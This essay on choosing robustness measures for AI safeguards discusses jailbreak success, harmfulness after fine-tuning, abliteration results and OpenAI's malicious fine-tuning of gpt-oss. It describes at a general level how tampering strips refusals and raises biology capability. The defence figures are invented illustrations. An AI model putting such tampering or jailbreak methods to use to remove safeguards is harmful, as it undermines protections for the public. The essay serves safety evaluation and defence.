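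A robustness claim should name the widest access that anyone will have while the claim stands. Forkast reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model, a download of about 1.56 terabytes, on 27 July 2026. People had previously used the model through a managed interface, so any evaluation that had covered only prompts was now out of date. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can always release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public.

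To find the measure that could prove a claim false, it helps to ask whether the claim would still hold given the worst possible result on each measure. Abliteration's 96% success rate against SEAM on AdvBench refutes the claim that SEAM makes a model's weights safe to publish, which is what the developer of an open model needs to know, but it doesn't refute the claim that SEAM resists fine-tuning.

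| Situation | Primary measure | Secondary measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A closed model behind an interface | Share of harmful requests that adaptive prompt attacks unlock within a stated budget, or expert time to a universal jailbreak | Wrongful refusals, leakage through harmless-looking questions, one tampering test |
| A provider's fine-tuning service | Harmfulness after fine-tuning through the service, with the provider's checks switched on | Jailbreaks against the fine-tuned model, cued questions |
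| Open weights | Worst harmfulness that any tampering attack reaches within a stated budget and utility constraint | Prompt attacks, attacks in sequence, the defended model's general ability |
| A developer who keeps training on imperfect data | Misbehaviour under cues that resemble the training data | Alignment drop on plain questions, jailbreaks |

The table assumes that refusal or good behaviour must survive. If the claim is that the model lacks some knowledge, the tester should replace the harmfulness score with accuracy on questions about that subject. The tester should then question a closed model repeatedly and adaptively, or fine-tune an open one on relevant papers.

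The fine-tuning service is tested as a whole because that is what a customer can attack. A provider can inspect the uploaded data and mix in safety examples, so testing the model alone would understate the protection. The last row covers a developer who faces no attacker but is worried about accidentally teaching the model bad behaviour, and plain questions can miss nearly all of that behaviour.

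### Fixing the test and the pass marks

An attack budget is easiest to justify in money or hours, because the number of training steps depends so much on the attacker's settings. The team should check the judge against human labels before the main run. Because it is tempting to change the budget or the judge after a favourite defence has done badly, the team should record both choices with a date.

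The utility constraint needs more than one ability test. When Qi and colleagues examined the second version of TAR, MMLU accuracy had fallen from 65.7% to 55.0%, a relative loss of 16%, which a rule allowing 20% would accept. A team that checked only MMLU would have missed the fall in accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, from 74.4% to 4.8%.

The same experiment shows why a narrow claim still needs broad secondary measures. This TAR model targets only hazardous biology, but Qi and colleagues also tested it on harmful instructions from HEx-PHI, a general benchmark. The model fulfilled 18.8% of them after the defence training, up from 4.3% before it. The researchers suspect that this training partly overwrote the model's original refusals.

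Pass marks are harder to justify than budgets. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute asks which thresholds suit a given level of risk, and answers with a worked safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues imagine a developer who hires red-teamers to measure how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then enters that estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the effort required would deter real attackers. The pass mark follows from how much misuse the developer will accept.

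Such a model relies partly on guesses about how many people would try and when they would give up. A written guess is still better than an unexplained round number, because somebody can correct it. Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds should be stricter for open-weight models, since the developer has no filters, monitoring or access controls to catch what the model lets through.

The institute suggests testing safeguards separately and then combining the results, because testing them all at once is often impractical. But separate tests would have missed the failure of the layered defence in *Deep Ignorance*, so at least one test should attack all the safeguards at once.

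The institute also tells developers to reassess their safeguards regularly as new jailbreaks appear. This works for closed models. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after outsiders found it excessively flattering. Developers of open-weight models have to do most of this reassessment before release and leave a wider safety margin.

### An example with three defences

Suppose a developer applies three defences, P, Q and R, to copies of the same model. The figures are invented, and lower is better in every column.

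| Defence | Jailbreak success | Harmfulness after fine-tuning | Leakage under cues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 4% | 0.85 | 12% |
| Q | 30% | 0.40 | 3% |
| R | 12% | 0.70 | 1% |

Each measure ranks a different defence first. P is the best choice for a closed model, and Q for open weights. R suits a developer who will keep training on imperfect data. Q is probably also the best choice for a fine-tuning service, but the developer would have to repeat the test through the service, where the provider's checks might shrink the differences between defences.

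Averaging the columns would not settle the comparison, because the result depends on the weights. Q has the lowest average with equal weights, but R has the lowest if the developer counts jailbreaks twice. Nothing in the data determines the right weights. The columns also have different units, since two are shares of answers or requests and one is a graded score.

Pass marks avoid the weights. If $m_1(d)$ is the result of defence $d$ on the primary measure, $m_j(d)$ its result on secondary measure $j$ and $c_j$ the pass mark for that measure, the choice is

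$$d^* = \arg\min_d\, m_1(d) \quad \text{subject to } m_j(d) \le c_j \text{ for every } j$$

Suppose the developer plans to publish the weights but requires a jailbreak success rate of at most 15%. This rules out Q, whose rate is 30%. Of the remaining defences, P and R, R has the lower harmfulness after fine-tuning, the primary measure, so the developer chooses R instead of Q. This raises harmfulness after fine-tuning from 0.40 to 0.70.

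The result depends entirely on where the developer puts the mark:

| Pass mark for jailbreak success | Choice for open weights |
| --- | --- |
| 30% or higher | Q |
| From 12% to just under 30% | R |
| From 4% to just under 12% | P |
| Below 4% | None |

A strict enough threshold selects P, which is the worst of the three after fine-tuning. Sampling error could also change whether R passes. If the jailbreak test used 50 requests, R's 12% has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so its true rate could be above the 15% threshold. With 300 requests, the standard error is about two points, and R's three-point margin is still fairly small.

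### Does the jailbreak mark make sense for open weights?

There is a reasonable case for it. Kuo and colleagues and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study of tampering that requires no training, both say that people who run a model themselves have easier options than fine-tuning, including prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Those users would find Q easier to misuse than R. Many people also use open models through someone else's website, where they can only type prompts.

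The case against is that an attacker who holds the weights can choose between prompts and fine-tuning, and will use whichever works better. Q's low harmfulness after fine-tuning and R's resistance to prompts are therefore not equally valuable. The attacker can fine-tune R and get a model that scores 0.70. R's resistance to prompts protects against this attacker only to the extent that fine-tuning is expensive, and for small models it may cost tens of dollars.

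Tse and colleagues note that once somebody has fine-tuned an open model for harm, they can share the result with any number of people. An unskilled user can then download the altered copy of R instead of fine-tuning it themselves. This is less of a worry for the largest models, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

On balance, the 15% mark should not be able to overrule the primary measure here. If the claim concerns people who hold the weights, the developer should choose Q and report the 30% prominently. If the developer also runs a public website for the model, that calls for a separate claim about people who can only send prompts, and the website can have its own filters. It does make sense to set a milder secondary requirement for the weights, that the defended model be no easier to jailbreak than the undefended one, because a defence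 that fails this makes the model worse for everyone who doesn't fine-tune it.

This choice depends on Q's 0.40 holding up under stronger attacks. If a longer attack or abliteration also brought Q to 0.85, Q would lose its advantage on fine-tuning, and its weakness against prompts would count heavily. The developer should attack Q hardest before choosing it, because overestimating its robustness would do the most damage.

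### Tampering tests for closed models

It is disputed whether developers of closed models should run tests that no customer could carry out. Che and colleagues think they should. They cite the safety-engineering principle that a critical system should withstand more stress than it will meet in use, as buildings are designed to carry several times their expected load. Fine-tuning can show that a model still has a harmful ability that an untried prompt might elicit, and weights can also leak.

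Casper (2025) goes further in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the same research, and argues that resistance to a short fine-tuning attack could be the basis of a safety case for a closed model. For open models, Casper thinks such resistance could support only the weaker argument that the release is probably no worse than what is already available. Casper bases this on the observations that current models are highly vulnerable to fine-tuning and that fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities at least as well as any other method.

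Qi and colleagues care more about what developers conclude from their tests than about which tests they run. They want developers to state a threat model for each defence and test the defence against strong, adaptive attacks within that threat model. They count a defence as progress even if it aims only to stop ordinary customers from weakening the safeguards by accident, but they distinguish this average-case safety problem from the worst-case security problem of stopping any attacker. On this view, a developer can reasonably skip tampering tests on a closed model if it claims nothing about leaked weights.

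The third position, that a closed model should be judged by the attacks its users can mount, is more a practice than a published argument. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra used prompts, and the safety case that Clymer and colleagues describe depends on how much effort users need to get past the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute does not argue against tampering tests, but its guidance on safeguards leaves protection against model theft out of scope. The strongest reason for this position is the harm that false alarms can do. If a developer required harmfulness after fine-tuning of at most 0.50, only Q would pass, and the developer would deploy Q even though it complies with 30% of harmful requests and P complies with 4%.

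The disagreement depends on how much prompt testing misses and how likely the weights are to leak. On the first question, the comparison by Che and colleagues is good evidence that fine-tuning gives an upper estimate, though they caution that prompts and tampering may work through different mechanisms. There are no good public figures on how likely a leak is.

A closed-model developer should therefore run a tampering test but not set a pass mark for it. A low score strongly supports the claim. A high score, like P's 0.85, is a reason to search further for prompts before trusting the 4%, but is not enough by itself to reject P. A developer who takes theft seriously should write a separate claim about stolen weights, using the row for open weights.

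### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced the open-weights version of this decision before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the same reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI used for its reasoning models.

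The researchers first gave the model extra training that rewarded compliance, which brought its refusal of unsafe prompts close to zero with little loss on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then trained it to be more capable in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser, collected existing question sets and had another model plant errors in laboratory protocols for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

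In biology, much of the gain came from the model no longer refusing. The released model scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it declined to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline but fell short of experts at finding faults in protocols. The retrained model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1, a leading open model at the time.

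Cybersecurity training achieved very little. The original model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most failures came from poor time management or clumsy use of tools. None of the models completed the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to "High" capability, the company's threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also examined whether releasing the model would significantly advance open models' capabilities in biology. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High. On most biology tests, another open model already matched gpt-oss-120b's score or came close to it. Wallace and colleagues say that their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

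The safeguards failed completely when judged by whether refusal survived fine-tuning, so the case for release rested on what the model could do without them. Capability without safeguards is a sensible primary measure for open weights when no defence holds, but it can support release only while the model is weak enough. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually cross the High threshold, and say developers will then probably need new approaches, such as methods that stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks.

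"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compared a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models that had not been maliciously fine-tuned. This understated the other models' worst case and made gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was, which is an error on the cautious side. The paper acknowledges that relative comparisons also have a different weakness, because a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a big step.

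The "worst case" is also an estimate. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and nobody tried restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that assessing the risks of open-weight models requires testing them under malicious fine-tuning, but that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

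Tests like OpenAI's were unusual in 2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were running comprehensive tests with the safeguards removed. The nearest successor in 2026 is a framework, not a new experiment. Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treat worst-case capability testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release. Z.AI publishes open models, so its releases will be a good test of whether the framework changes anything.

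### How the choice goes wrong

Most mistakes in choosing a measure leave traces that a careful reader can find in the published report.

| Mistake | How it shows in a report |
| --- | --- |
| The claim is wider than the test | The word "robust" appears without an attacker, and the methods cover only prompts or only fine-tuning |
| The team chose the primary measure after seeing the results | The headline measure differs from the one in the team's plan or earlier work, and the defence wins on that measure alone |
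| The measure does not match what must survive | A claim of removed knowledge rests on refusals or on a single multiple-choice score |
| The test attack is the one the defence trained against | The same data, optimiser or number of steps appears in the defence's training and in the attack |
| The attack stopped too early | There is one step count and no curve, or the curve is still rising at its last point |
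| The pass mark made the decision | The threshold has no stated reason, or a small change to it would alter the choice |
| The defence won by damaging the model | There is only one ability score, or no comparison with the undefended model |

A report on a defence should include:

- the claim in one sentence, the attacker's access, and the date on which the team fixed the primary measure;
- the worst result on that measure, with the average beside it, for both the defended and undefended models;
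- the attack budget in money or hours, and a curve of results against it;
- the judge, and how often it agreed with people on a sample of the defended model's answers;
- general ability before and after the attack, on at least two different kinds of test;
- every secondary result, with its pass mark and the reason for it;
- the number of requests and random seeds, and the resulting uncertainty;
- any rank reversal, and the situation in which it would change the choice;
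- the attacks that the team knew about but did not try.
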